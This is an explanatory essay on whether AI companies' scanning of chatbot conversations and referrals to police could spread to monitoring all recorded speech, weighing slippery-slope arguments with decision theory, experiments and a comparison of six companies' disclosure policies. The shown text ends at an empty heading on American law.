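# Monitoring AI conversations: would it lead to monitoring all recorded speech?

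## What is claimed about monitoring AI conversations

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT; others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI conversation is the provider's stored record of what a user types or says to the chatbot and what it answers. Providers monitor these conversations by having software, and sometimes staff, examine them for signs of danger or wrongdoing. Occasionally a provider makes a referral, meaning it sends a conversation to the police without being asked.

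Some critics object to monitoring AI conversations in itself, but many worry more about what it will lead to. They argue that if companies are allowed to scan what people tell a chatbot, then in time companies or governments will scan all recorded speech, meaning any words that someone keeps in searchable form, such as messages, email, notes, documents, and transcripts of calls and meetings. This is a slippery-slope argument, an argument against a step that may be acceptable in itself because it makes a later, unacceptable step more likely.

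Monitoring AI conversations could already affect a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. Hannaford (2026), in a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, puts the February figure at about 900 million.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a plan to shoot a neighbour. The message goes to OpenAI's servers, the model answers, and both the message and the answer stay in the user's account. According to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats remain there until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already unlinked it from the account or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons.

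Meanwhile, automated tools scan the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats and harmless talk), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. If the tools flag a message, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. For a serious breach, the user loses the account, and sometimes any others they hold, but can appeal. In the few cases that go further, investigators assess the risk, and if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible so that a case can qualify even if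 the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of disclosure into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and later use. The words stay the same throughout, but who has them and why changes. At detection, the purpose shifts from answering the user to finding risks. At review, a person reads what the user wrote. At referral, the police receive it, possibly with account details, and the purpose can then shift again, from preventing harm to punishing someone. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 that went through all five stages. A woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its staff reviewed them and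 contacted the authorities. She now faces a second-degree felony charge.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. In work cited by Cheon and colleagues, Christakis notes that companies mostly do not disclose the volumes and error rates of their referrals. If the tools flagged only one in 100,000 ChatGPT users each week, reviewers would have 12,000 people to look at.

### The disclosure of August 2025

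Much of the public argument goes back to one paragraph in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in mental distress published on August 26, 2025. OpenAI wrote that when it detects someone planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversations and can ban the account, and the company may refer the case to law enforcement if reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

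Much of the angry reaction concerned practical problems. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai asked how the company would find a user's location for emergency responders, and what would stop a hoaxer from posing as someone else and typing threats to bring armed police to that person's door. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and need confidentiality when they do. Others expected that, under pressure, OpenAI would abandon its exemption for self-harm. The developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about large technology companies' cooperation with US government surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI was already forwarding interesting material.

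Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, instead blamed the people who had sued OpenAI and campaigned against it over what unwell users did. He called the monitoring a predictable result. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) makes the same case at length. It treats the monitoring as OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT had given him information about methods. On this view, society is building a surveillance state "one panicked corporate liability case at a time".

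The dates only partly fit that explanation. Lawsuits may well push companies to monitor more than they otherwise would, but OpenAI's post described an existing practice, which was running by June 2025, two months before OpenAI published the post. That June, an automated review flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, over messages about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the police, decided that the messages fell short of the company's threshold, and banned the account. Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026.

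### Four forms of monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for arrangements of very unequal strength, and a critic of one may have no quarrel with another.

The monitoring OpenAI described is discretionary, meaning that a company examines conversations by choice and under its own rules. It can loosen, tighten or drop those rules, and a user who dislikes them can try another service. The weakness for users is that no legislature or court approves the rules beforehand.

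A reporting duty legally requires a company to tell the authorities what it has found, but does not require it to look. In the United States, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they have actual knowledge of it. A company that does not look will have little to report, and for that reason Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, warns that an overbroad duty could tempt AI companies to stop monitoring. Lior expects, though, that courts would not accept wilful blindness as an excuse.

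A search duty legally requires companies to monitor their services. No provider under that law can offer an unmonitored service, so users cannot avoid monitoring by switching between those providers. Legislators can create such a duty without using the word "search". Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to immediately interrupt any chat in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre argues in the Epoch Times that a company can comply only by monitoring everything. That seems right for software, since a program cannot find the chats it must interrupt without checking the others too, but employees would not necessarily read them all.

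The last form is a legal duty to retain data or build in access. A company must keep certain records, or design its systems so that the police can access them, but nobody has to examine anything at the time. Critics cite Canada's Bill C-22, which passed in June 2026. As Hannaford described it in May, the bill would let the government require companies to retain metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said) and to build in a capacity for disclosure. This form is the mildest with respect to content but may have the broadest reach. Hannaford notes that the bill's definition of an "electronic service provider" covers practically anyone who offers an electronic service to people in Canada, so chatbots and email fall under the same rule from the start.

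### The argument, premise by premise

Critics tend to state the slippery-slope argument in pieces. Assembled, it looks like this:

1. Companies and governments are already taking the first step. Providers monitor AI conversations and refer some users to the police, and legislators are beginning to write duties into law.
2. Nobody can keep AI conversations apart from other recorded speech for long. They sit on the same kind of servers, and people put the same things into them as into emails and notes.
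3. Identifiable mechanisms lead from the first step to the feared outcome, among them lawsuits, legal precedent and a public that gets used to the practice.
4. History shows surveillance powers spreading in this way.
5. The feared outcome would be grave.
6. Therefore companies and legislators should refuse the first step, or bind it tightly.

Premise 1 is plainly true of discretionary monitoring and only partly true of a search duty. Premises 3 and 4 support each other, because a critic who has few precedents or cannot trace the mechanism in advance can rely on the other kind of argument. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written on the theory of slippery slopes, describes one such mechanism in *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. American injury law already expects people to take reasonable care when they do something that might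 help another person cause harm. If courts applied that duty to products that can observe their users, a carmaker might have to tell the police about a driver who seems drunk, or Google might have to report a suspicious search. Volokh leaves open whether courts would go that far, but thinks that judges or legislatures may have to act to prevent it.

Michael Geist, a specialist in internet law at the University of Ottawa, states premise 2 most plainly. Technology companies handle nearly everything people write, from text messages to articles on cloud services, so disclosure standards for chatbots "would presumably apply to virtually all written expression", according to Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist added that people would hesitate to have Google monitor email and report on it, and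 that a chatbot is not significantly different. This similarity might be used to justify monitoring email, but it might also be used to extend email's privacy protections to chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, supports extending the protections. It holds that users have the same constitutional expectation of privacy in a question to a chatbot as in a draft email, so the police need a warrant for either.

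Few commentators reject monitoring outright. Geist thinks OpenAI's procedure sounds reasonable, opposes a law that would lower the threshold for reporting, and asks for published criteria and yearly figures. Hannaford would allow the state access with a warrant when a threat is serious, imminent and credible. Techdirt comes closest to rejecting monitoring and would put the effort into mental-health care instead.

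### Three versions of the feared outcome

"It will spread" can mean at least three things, and they do not depend on the same premises.

The claim can mean that monitoring stays with AI conversations, but companies or governments look for more in them than threats of violence. This is an example of function creep, the use of a surveillance power or system for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. EFF's examples of sensitive prompts, such as how to get abortion pills or how to protect oneself at a protest, show what critics have in mind. This version does not need premise 2, because a government could widen the list of purposes every year without monitoring anyone's email.

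Geist and Volokh instead fear that monitoring will spread to other kinds of speech and other devices. The purpose might stay as narrow as it is now, such as preventing killings, while the scanning extends to private messages, documents and recorded calls. This is the strict form of the feared outcome, and the argument that it would happen fails without premise 2.

The remaining version concerns private thought. An essay in UnHerd on the Tumbler Ridge case describes people who use chatbots to try out "ideas, personas, fantasies and confessions", thinking out loud on a platform that belongs to someone else. People earlier used diaries and the confessional for this, and the authorities could not routinely see into them. A chatbot company holds only the thoughts that users choose to type. But monitoring can reach more of people's thinking without a new law or a new kind of record whenever they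 type more of it into a chatbot, and ChatGPT gained some 300 million weekly users between February and September 2026. Critics expect a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or questions because someone may be watching. Hannaford argues on principle that a society is not free if its citizens must think twice before asking a question.

### What the other side answers

Those who want more monitoring mostly talk about people who have died, not about whether monitoring would spread. After meeting OpenAI's executives, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in a statement quoted by BetaKit that a company's own checks are by themselves "not sufficient when public safety is at stake". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a legal minimum threshold for reporting, so that protecting children would come before shareholders' interests. In these statements, neither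 man denied that monitoring could spread. Other politicians have been more dismissive of that concern. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* covers the governing party's response to critics of Bill C-22.

Lior takes the worry more seriously and proposes a legal duty designed to address it. The duty is modeled on the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. An AI company would owe a similar duty, but only for conversations that its automated systems have already flagged. Lior expects that companies eager to reassure their customers would then make all other conversations inaccessible, and concedes that a broader duty could encourage surveillance and let governments collect and misuse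 the results. The proposal limits what people read much more than what software processes, because a classifier has to process every conversation to flag a few. Critics expect somebody to reuse that system.

A commenter on the Techdirt article replied more bluntly that governments shape companies' incentives all the time and could reward humane policies as well as cautious ones. Anyone who wants more privacy, the commenter wrote, should admit that it means fewer interventions, some of which might have saved a life.

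## When a slippery-slope argument is a good argument

Critics of AI monitoring rely on slippery-slope arguments, which introductory logic books often list as a fallacy. Legal scholars tend to take these arguments more seriously than moral philosophers do. Some of the confusion arises because people use the same name for two different arguments, one about consistency and one about what others will do.

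### Logical and causal slopes

The logical version holds that no principled line separates the first step from the feared outcome, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an overview in the journal Philosophy Compass, illustrates it with John Keown's case against voluntary euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who kills a patient on request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing patients who cannot say what they want. Such reasoning can be used either to reject the first step or to accept the feared outcome. Some supporters of cognitive enhancement point out that schools already try to improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, and conclude that acting directly on the brain is fine too. Geist's comparison of chatbots with email can also be used either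 way.

Another version of the argument, which philosophers widely agree is invalid, relies on many small steps. Someone might argue that if a company may report a planned murder, it may also report a planned stabbing, then a planned beating, then a threat that the user may not mean, and so on down to an angry remark, because there is no obvious place to stop. This reasoning fails because two cases can be very different even if there is no sharp line between them. A town still has reason to set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, even though a limit of 28 or 32 might save as many lives.

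The causal version predicts that if people take the first step, they or others will go further, whether or not logic requires it. Pointing to a good distinction between the first step and later ones does not refute this, since people may ignore the distinction. Bad logic can even help the prediction come true. The philosopher Bernard Williams borrowed an example from Nelson Goodman, in which experts accepted Han van Meegeren's increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a body of work that already included the earlier fakes. Similarly, a scanning rule could seem modest to people who compare it with last year's rule, even if it would seem extreme compared with having no rule at all.

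The case against monitoring AI conversations is mostly causal, so it depends on evidence about how people and institutions behave.

### What counts as a slippery slope

In 1985, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer described the causal version as a contrast between two cases. As Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, the "instant case" is a tolerable answer to a current problem, and the "danger case" is an intolerable situation that does not exist yet but might. Anyone who makes the argument concedes that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself.

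That concession separates slippery-slope arguments from similar ones. Someone who thinks it wrong for a company to read private chats at all doesn't need to predict what that would lead to. Schauer also sets apart what he calls arguments from excess breadth, which object that a rule already covers too much. His example is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb, justified on the ground that they might endanger the public. That reason would commit the state to banning a good deal of other material. Hannaford's complaint that Canada's Bill C-22 covers practically every electronic service is an argument of this kind, since the bill already covers email.

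Mayo adds two conditions. The danger has to lie in later decisions, so the claim that drunk driving leads to accidents is not a slippery-slope argument. There must also be intermediate cases between the starting point and the feared outcome, because without them the drop would be a cliff rather than a slope.

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, drops the second condition and defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which someone might like, ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which that person opposes. The definition applies whether B follows through logic or psychology, through courts or legislatures, in small steps or in one jump. The person deciding has to ask how much they like A, how much they dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to B.

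The philosopher Hugh LaFollette thinks Volokh's definition is much too broad. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), he objects that it covers every argument from bad consequences, and he would keep the name for cases where a series of small, similar steps leads to the bad result. He may be right about classification, but Volokh's definition is more useful for a practical decision. A voter who dreads the scanning of all email has the same reason to worry whether legislators authorize it in ten amendments or in one.

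Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also stress that the first step need only make the later one more likely, so "It won't necessarily happen" doesn't rebut the argument. But people who make slippery-slope arguments ought to be equally modest, and LaFollette complains that they rarely conclude that a step is only *probably* wrong.

### Weighing the first step

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, ground the argument in decision theory, which tells people to choose the option with the best expected result, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. Suppose someone can put the benefit of the first step, after subtracting its immediate costs, on the same scale as the harm of the feared outcome. Taking the step then yields the benefit, minus the harm multiplied by its probability with the step. Refusing yields no benefit, and still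 leaves the harm multiplied by its probability without the step. Comparing the two gives a simple test. The first step is worth refusing only if

benefit < (risk with the step − risk without it) × harm.

The difference in the brackets is the added risk.

Suppose monitoring AI conversations has a benefit of 10 and monitoring all recorded speech would do a harm of 200. Suppose also that the probability of monitoring all recorded speech is 15% if companies monitor AI conversations and 10% if they don't. Monitoring AI conversations then has an expected value of 10 − 30 = −20, and not monitoring them also has an expected value of −20. The two are equal because monitoring AI conversations adds 5 percentage points of risk, and 5% of 200 is 10, the same as the benefit.

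The 10% chance that the outcome happens without the step is easy to overlook. A critic who multiplies 200 by 15% gets an expected harm of 30, which makes a step worth 10 look like a very bad choice, but 20 of that 30 is expected anyway. Corner and colleagues describe the strength of a slippery-slope argument in terms of how probable the outcome is given the first step. Deciding whether to take the step also requires knowing how probable the outcome is without it.

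A small change in the estimated risk can also reverse the result. Refusing is better by 2 if the risk after taking the step is 16%, and taking the step is better by 2 if the risk is 14%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a surveillance state to the nearest percentage point, so people who use the test honestly will often be unsure. The test is good for identifying which facts would change the answer.

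One such fact is whether anything can lower the risk. If a legal safeguard cut the 15% to 12% and left the benefit intact, the step's expected harm would fall to 4, for a net benefit of 6. Volokh uses "slippery slope inefficiency" to mean the loss when people reject a measure they agree is beneficial because they reasonably fear what others will do with it. He suggests that firm constitutional rights can prevent this loss, since people will more readily accept a small burden on a right if they trust the courts to block a large one.

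Sometimes the feared outcome is so bad that even a tiny added risk seems enough to reject a proposal. If the harm were 20,000 instead of 200, one chance in 2,000 would cancel a benefit of 10. To show how this reasoning can fail, LaFollette compares the claim that nuclear power might lead to a meltdown with the claim that educating the poor might. The meltdown is equally terrible in both cases, but only nuclear power has a plausible causal connection with it. Without evidence of such a connection, the size of the harm is no reason to reject a proposal.

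Taking the first step can also reduce the risk of the feared outcome. Suppose companies stop monitoring AI conversations, and a user they could have noticed then kills several people. Legislators might respond by requiring companies to search more broadly than they ever had. If that is likely enough, refusing the first step increases the risk, and a person who fears the outcome should support discretionary monitoring.

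### Long chains and separate routes

Slippery-slope arguments are often told as stories. A company scans chats for threats, then a court holds another company liable for not scanning, then a legislature requires scanning by law, then it extends the law to private messages, and then to stored documents. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that each of these five steps has a 70% chance of happening if the previous one has happened. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all five happen is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Even at 90% per step, the chance is only 59%.

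Critics can answer that several routes may lead to the same outcome. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, but finds only two of them fairly plausible. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is a little over 42%. This helps the critics' case a good deal, but independence is a strong assumption. A terrorist attack could push courts, legislatures and companies in the same direction at once, while in quiet years none of them moves. When routes tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than 42%.

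Suppose those three routes exist whatever happens to AI conversations, and monitoring AI conversations opens a fourth. The total risk rises from about 42% to about 52%, so the fourth route adds 10 percentage points, not 17. Any one step adds less risk when there are already more ways to reach the feared outcome. A critic who insists that governments will eventually scan everything therefore weakens the case against this particular step.

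### Objections and replies

**"We can draw the line later."** One objection is that future legislators can refuse to scan email if doing so would be wrong. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, since the slippery-slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as automata who cannot resist doing the wrong thing. The usual reply is that "we" may not be the ones deciding. Volokh says the question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in the same place, and a minority who would draw it elsewhere can decide the outcome if they hold the swing votes.

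Volokh gives an example in the article's conclusion, as reposted on The Volokh Conspiracy. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of the Princeton Regional Health Commission said there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was concerned with minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns, so her assurance was evidently unreliable. But the episode doesn't prove that the rule on machines caused the ban, which the same officials might have passed anyway. Many people who now eat in smoke-free restaurants also welcome the ban.

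Perhaps those who accept the feared outcome later will be right to accept it. The philosopher Thomas Douglas goes further, arguing that the more likely people are to come to accept something, the less likely it is to be bad. *Slippery Slope Arguments* replies that this misses the most common worry, which is that people whose values already differ from ours will get their way. This is a good reply in the case of surveillance, because a government can expand a power without first persuading the people it watches.

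**"It proves too much."** The objection is that slippery-slope reasoning would also rule out police forces and search warrants. Creating a police force may lead to arming it, and Volokh concedes that in some places the police have ended up serving a police state. The objection would succeed if any added risk were a reason to refuse a policy, but the test also counts the benefit, and most people think a society without police would be so much worse that the risk is worth running. The objection does show that a critic of monitoring has to estimate what monitoring achieves as well as describe where it might lead.

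In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), David Enoch argues that using slippery-slope arguments is itself a slippery slope. These arguments rely on the fact that people are imperfect at making distinctions and at acting on them. For the same reason, he argues, people will be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. Using the good ones will lead to using the bad ones, so it is better to use none.

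Experiments by Corner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Participants found slippery-slope arguments stronger when the outcome was more likely or worse, as decision theory recommends. Enoch's argument also has to be judged by weighing how likely and how bad the outcome is, which is the test it would have us give up. It works only if the extra bad arguments would do more harm than losing the good warnings, and that is hardly obvious.

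The point LaFollette presses hardest is that a slippery-slope argument gets all its force from the evidence behind it. Suppose a counsellor warns Bob, an alcoholic, against a single drink at an office party. The advice is sound because the counsellor knows that single drinks have repeatedly led Bob back to drunkenness. Talk of a slope adds nothing to that record. Someone who gives such a warning without a record like this is merely playing on the listener's fears.

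LaFollette is right that the metaphor proves nothing, but the evidence about a new surveillance power will never be as good as Bob's history. A country introduces such a power once, and nobody can observe what would have happened there without it. Volokh planned to illustrate the article with real legal slippery slopes but gave up, because it is generally very hard to tell whether one law caused another. People therefore have to estimate the added risk from mechanisms and imperfect precedents, which is worth doing whether or not they call it a slippery-slope argument. LaFollette would accept most of this, and calls the fear of giving an inch to a group that wants a mile "far from crazy", though not strictly a slippery slope.

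LaFollette also complains that slippery-slope arguments mostly defend the status quo. An American preacher of the 1840s warned that if slaves were freed, a Black man might become a governor, and others legislators and judges. The prediction was sound, but the argument was monstrous because the preacher counted the outcome as a harm. Critics of monitoring are less likely to make that mistake, since few people on either side want all recorded speech monitored. They are also not always defending the status quo. OpenAI was monitoring conversations by June 2025, so anyone who uses the argument against discretionary monitoring is asking for a change.

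### Who finds the argument convincing, and why

In the earliest of these experiments, Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff University short slippery-slope arguments on four topics, including identity cards and euthanasia. They varied how likely the bad outcome seemed and how bad it was, and both changed the students' ratings, as they should. But the experimenters wrote into each text whether the outcome was likely, and in a public debate people disagree about that.

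A further experiment showed how one decision can change where people draw a line. Students read that areas of Finland qualified for protection as places of natural beauty if they had an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. The students then had to classify an area with 179. Of the 15 students who had been told that an area with 194 species qualified, 11 said that the area with 179 did too. None of the 15 who had been told the same about an area with 218 species said so. Other students, who saw the same figures in a slippery-slope argument, found the argument more convincing in the version with 194 species than in the version with 218 (average ratings of 4 and 2.6).

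Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, followed this up with three main experiments. They confirmed that people find the argument stronger when the outcome is more probable and when they see similar items classified in the same category. In the last experiment, the more confident participants were in their classifications, the stronger they tended to find the argument, and this relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were. The researchers conclude that many slippery-slope arguments may have an objective basis, because classifying one case changes how people classify similar cases.

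That is some support for the critics' fear that people who accept scanning chatbots will come to see scanning email as the same sort of thing. The support is limited, because subtraction can measure how similar two animal counts are but not how similar a chatbot is to a diary. *Slippery Slope Arguments* notes that someone who finds gay marriage deeply unnatural may sincerely expect it to lead to marriage between species, without realizing how obvious the difference is to everybody else. A person's own feeling that two things are alike is therefore weak evidence of what others will do.

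How convincing a slippery-slope argument seems also depends on the listener. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, report 15 studies with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Most participants rated how logical they found everyday slippery-slope arguments, such as one in which a single cookie leads to ten and then to 15 regained pounds. Conservatives rated them as more logical than liberals did. On average, a person one standard deviation further to the right gave ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Political extremity made no reliable difference. The effect is modest and the researchers avoided political topics, so these results are a weak basis for predicting who will believe a slippery-slope argument about surveillance. Civil libertarians on the left often make such arguments.

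Other results from the same project give some reason to distrust slippery-slope arguments that sound convincing. In one study, some participants read that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and before long be completely broke. Others read only that if Dan spends the extra $5, he will soon be broke. People found the arguments with the middle step more logical, but the longer version can't be more probable, because it requires everything in the shorter version plus the extra step. In another study, the researchers asked some participants to think carefully and hid the rating scale for ten seconds, and the average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. In four political communities on Reddit, comments that ChatGPT coded as containing more slippery-slope thinking got more upvotes, though its coding exactly matched that of human coders only about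 two-thirds of the time.

Some of the factors that raised the ratings in these experiments are good reasons to take an argument seriously. A likelier or worse outcome makes the first step riskier, and a slide can be more likely when a new case is close to one that people have already accepted. But an extra step in the story, a hasty reading and the listener's politics also raised the ratings, and none of these affects Dan's bank balance. So an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that its prediction is true. Rizzo and Whitman point out that if people believe the argument, they may never take the first step, and then nobody will find out whether the argument was right.

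## How AI conversations are monitored and reported now

The critics' first premise is about the present, so checking it requires no predictions. Companies monitor AI conversations and refer some users to the police. It is less clear how extensive this monitoring and reporting is, whether it is still expanding, and how much of it the law requires.

### Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the killings at Tumbler Ridge, but did not tell the police. It later explained that it had found no credible and imminent plan. Cheon and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already found the conversations, so the issue was its threshold for referring them to the police. Nobody knows whether a warning would have saved the eight people who died.

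OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referrals, so that a user can be referred without naming a target, a weapon or a date. It described the new criteria, which it had already adopted, in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated February 26, 2026, and published them in April. Cheon and colleagues expect the company to miss fewer attackers this way, but warn that it may start referring people for what reviewers predict they will do, rather than for plans they have revealed. The change, which no law required, came within months of a missed case and is the clearest example so far of a company widening its own monitoring.

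In the Florida case, Anthropic called the police. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the arrest report. Investigators said that Anthropic's platform looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident, and court records show a felony charge filed on September 30. The sheriff said the woman later told deputies that she uses AI like a "diary". Her arraignment was due on November 2.

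The charge falls under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws presuppose that another person received the threat or could see it, so a court may have to decide whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. They might, because the company's reviewers can read them, in which case monitoring would be part of what makes the message a crime.

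According to a Tom's Hardware headline, this was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. Three cases are very few for services with more than a billion users, but these are only the ones journalists heard about.

### What a justified referral would require

Cheon and colleagues' October 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of what companies tell the public about referrals. It uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, every flow of information belongs to a context with its own norms, and a flow can violate privacy even if the information was never secret. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. If the recipient, the type of information or the condition for passing it on changes, someone has to justify the flow again.

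The researchers apply this to each of the five stages between a conversation and its later use by the state. They start from the principle that a company may use a conversation only to answer the user, and must justify any other use. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse, provided that the company discloses how far these go. They acknowledge that this principle is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who thinks a company owes as much to strangers as to its users would view referrals more favourably.

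To get from there to specific conditions, they compared three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health-privacy rules, the emergency exception for stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. The result was eight criteria:

1. Severity: the risk is one of serious harm to someone's life or physical safety (required).
2. Imminence: the harm is about to happen (presumptive).
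3. Identifiable target: it is apparent which person, place or group is at risk (presumptive).
4. Judgement: the decision rests on facts in the conversation, a person reviews it first, and the company has published which facts count (required).
5. Recipient: only risks to others go to the police, while self-harm goes to crisis support (recommended).
6. Minimal information: the company discloses what types of information it hands over, and hands over only what is necessary (required).
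7. Later use: the state separately controls the use of a conversation to punish the user for that conversation (recommended, and addressed to governments).
8. Notice: the company publishes its criteria and procedures in advance (required), and tells the user about a referral once the danger has passed (recommended).

A company must meet a "presumptive" condition unless a narrow exception applies that it has disclosed beforehand. The researchers made imminence presumptive, although all three sets of rules require it in some form, which would usually count towards making it mandatory. They relaxed it because a strict rule would miss someone who writes about buying a gun for an attack but has not chosen a date. They would allow a referral in that case if a human reviewer confirms that the writer intends to attack and could realistically do so. OpenAI made a similar compromise after Tumbler Ridge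 but did not publish what its reviewers must confirm.

Under these criteria, Anthropic should refer someone who writes that they have a knife and will harm a particular person tonight, but not someone who vents that they "want to kill them" with no means, date or preparation. The Florida messages fall in between because they named a place and a weapon but, as far as published accounts show, no date. The exception could cover them if Anthropic's reviewers had good reason to think she meant it.

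### What six companies disclose

Three of the researchers read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of service and safety notices. Each independently judged every company on eight points, giving 48 verdicts. All three agreed on 41, and the majority decided the other seven. This agreement shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the guidelines are right.

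Companies often have a narrow statement about referrals in one document and a broad right to share data in another. The researchers first went by the broad wording, then decided that the document dealing specifically with referrals should prevail, and judged seven of the 48 points again. Under this rule, OpenAI is the only company that limits referrals to imminent physical danger, while no company does under the opposite rule.

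The table gives the main wording for each company, as reported by Cheon and colleagues.

| Company | When it may disclose a conversation | Who decides | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; the privacy policy is broader | Trained staff review the case | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Anthropic | To prevent serious harm to people or property; the terms also allow reports at its sole discretion | Not stated | Inputs, outputs and actions, among other things |
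| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated | "Limited information", which can include content |
| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, from risk of death to violations of its terms | Not stated | "Information" |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | "Personal information" |
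| xAI | Protection of rights, property or anyone's personal safety | Not stated | Inputs and outputs |

The provisions for Google and xAI do not name the police as a recipient, though their wording is broad enough to include them.

No company says which facts trigger a referral. None says that it must be able to identify who is at risk, or that it will tell the user about a referral afterwards. Five of the six promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government asks for their data. A user is therefore more likely to hear about a police request than about a report the company made on its own initiative.

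These documents are an imperfect guide to what companies do, because practice can be more careful than policy, and presumably less careful too. Anthropic's policies don't promise that a person will review a conversation before a referral, but in the Florida case, reviewers looked at the conversation first, according to the arrest report.

The broad clauses matter most for function creep. OpenAI updated its privacy policy in September 2026, five months after its notice about imminent violence. The policy still lets it share data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or if it decides at its sole discretion that a user has broken its terms. Anthropic reserves similar discretion to report users. Either company could start reporting quite different conduct without changing its privacy policy or terms, and users might find out only when someone is arrested. Cheon and colleagues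 propose adding a sentence to the broad clauses saying that referrals follow the narrower criteria.

Companies have also begun to alert people other than the police. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets ChatGPT notify someone the user has chosen if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. Trained staff review each notification, and the contact does not receive the chat. In July Meta announced alerts to parents of teenagers who show signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot. Staff review these alerts too, but Meta says it will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent if a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

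Monitoring now serves more purposes than it did in August 2025, and more people may learn of the results. Some critics predicted then that OpenAI would give up its policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police. The company has not announced this change. Instead, it can refer these cases to a person the user chooses. This still expands monitoring, but people who fear the police have much less reason to object to it.

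### What American law allows and requires

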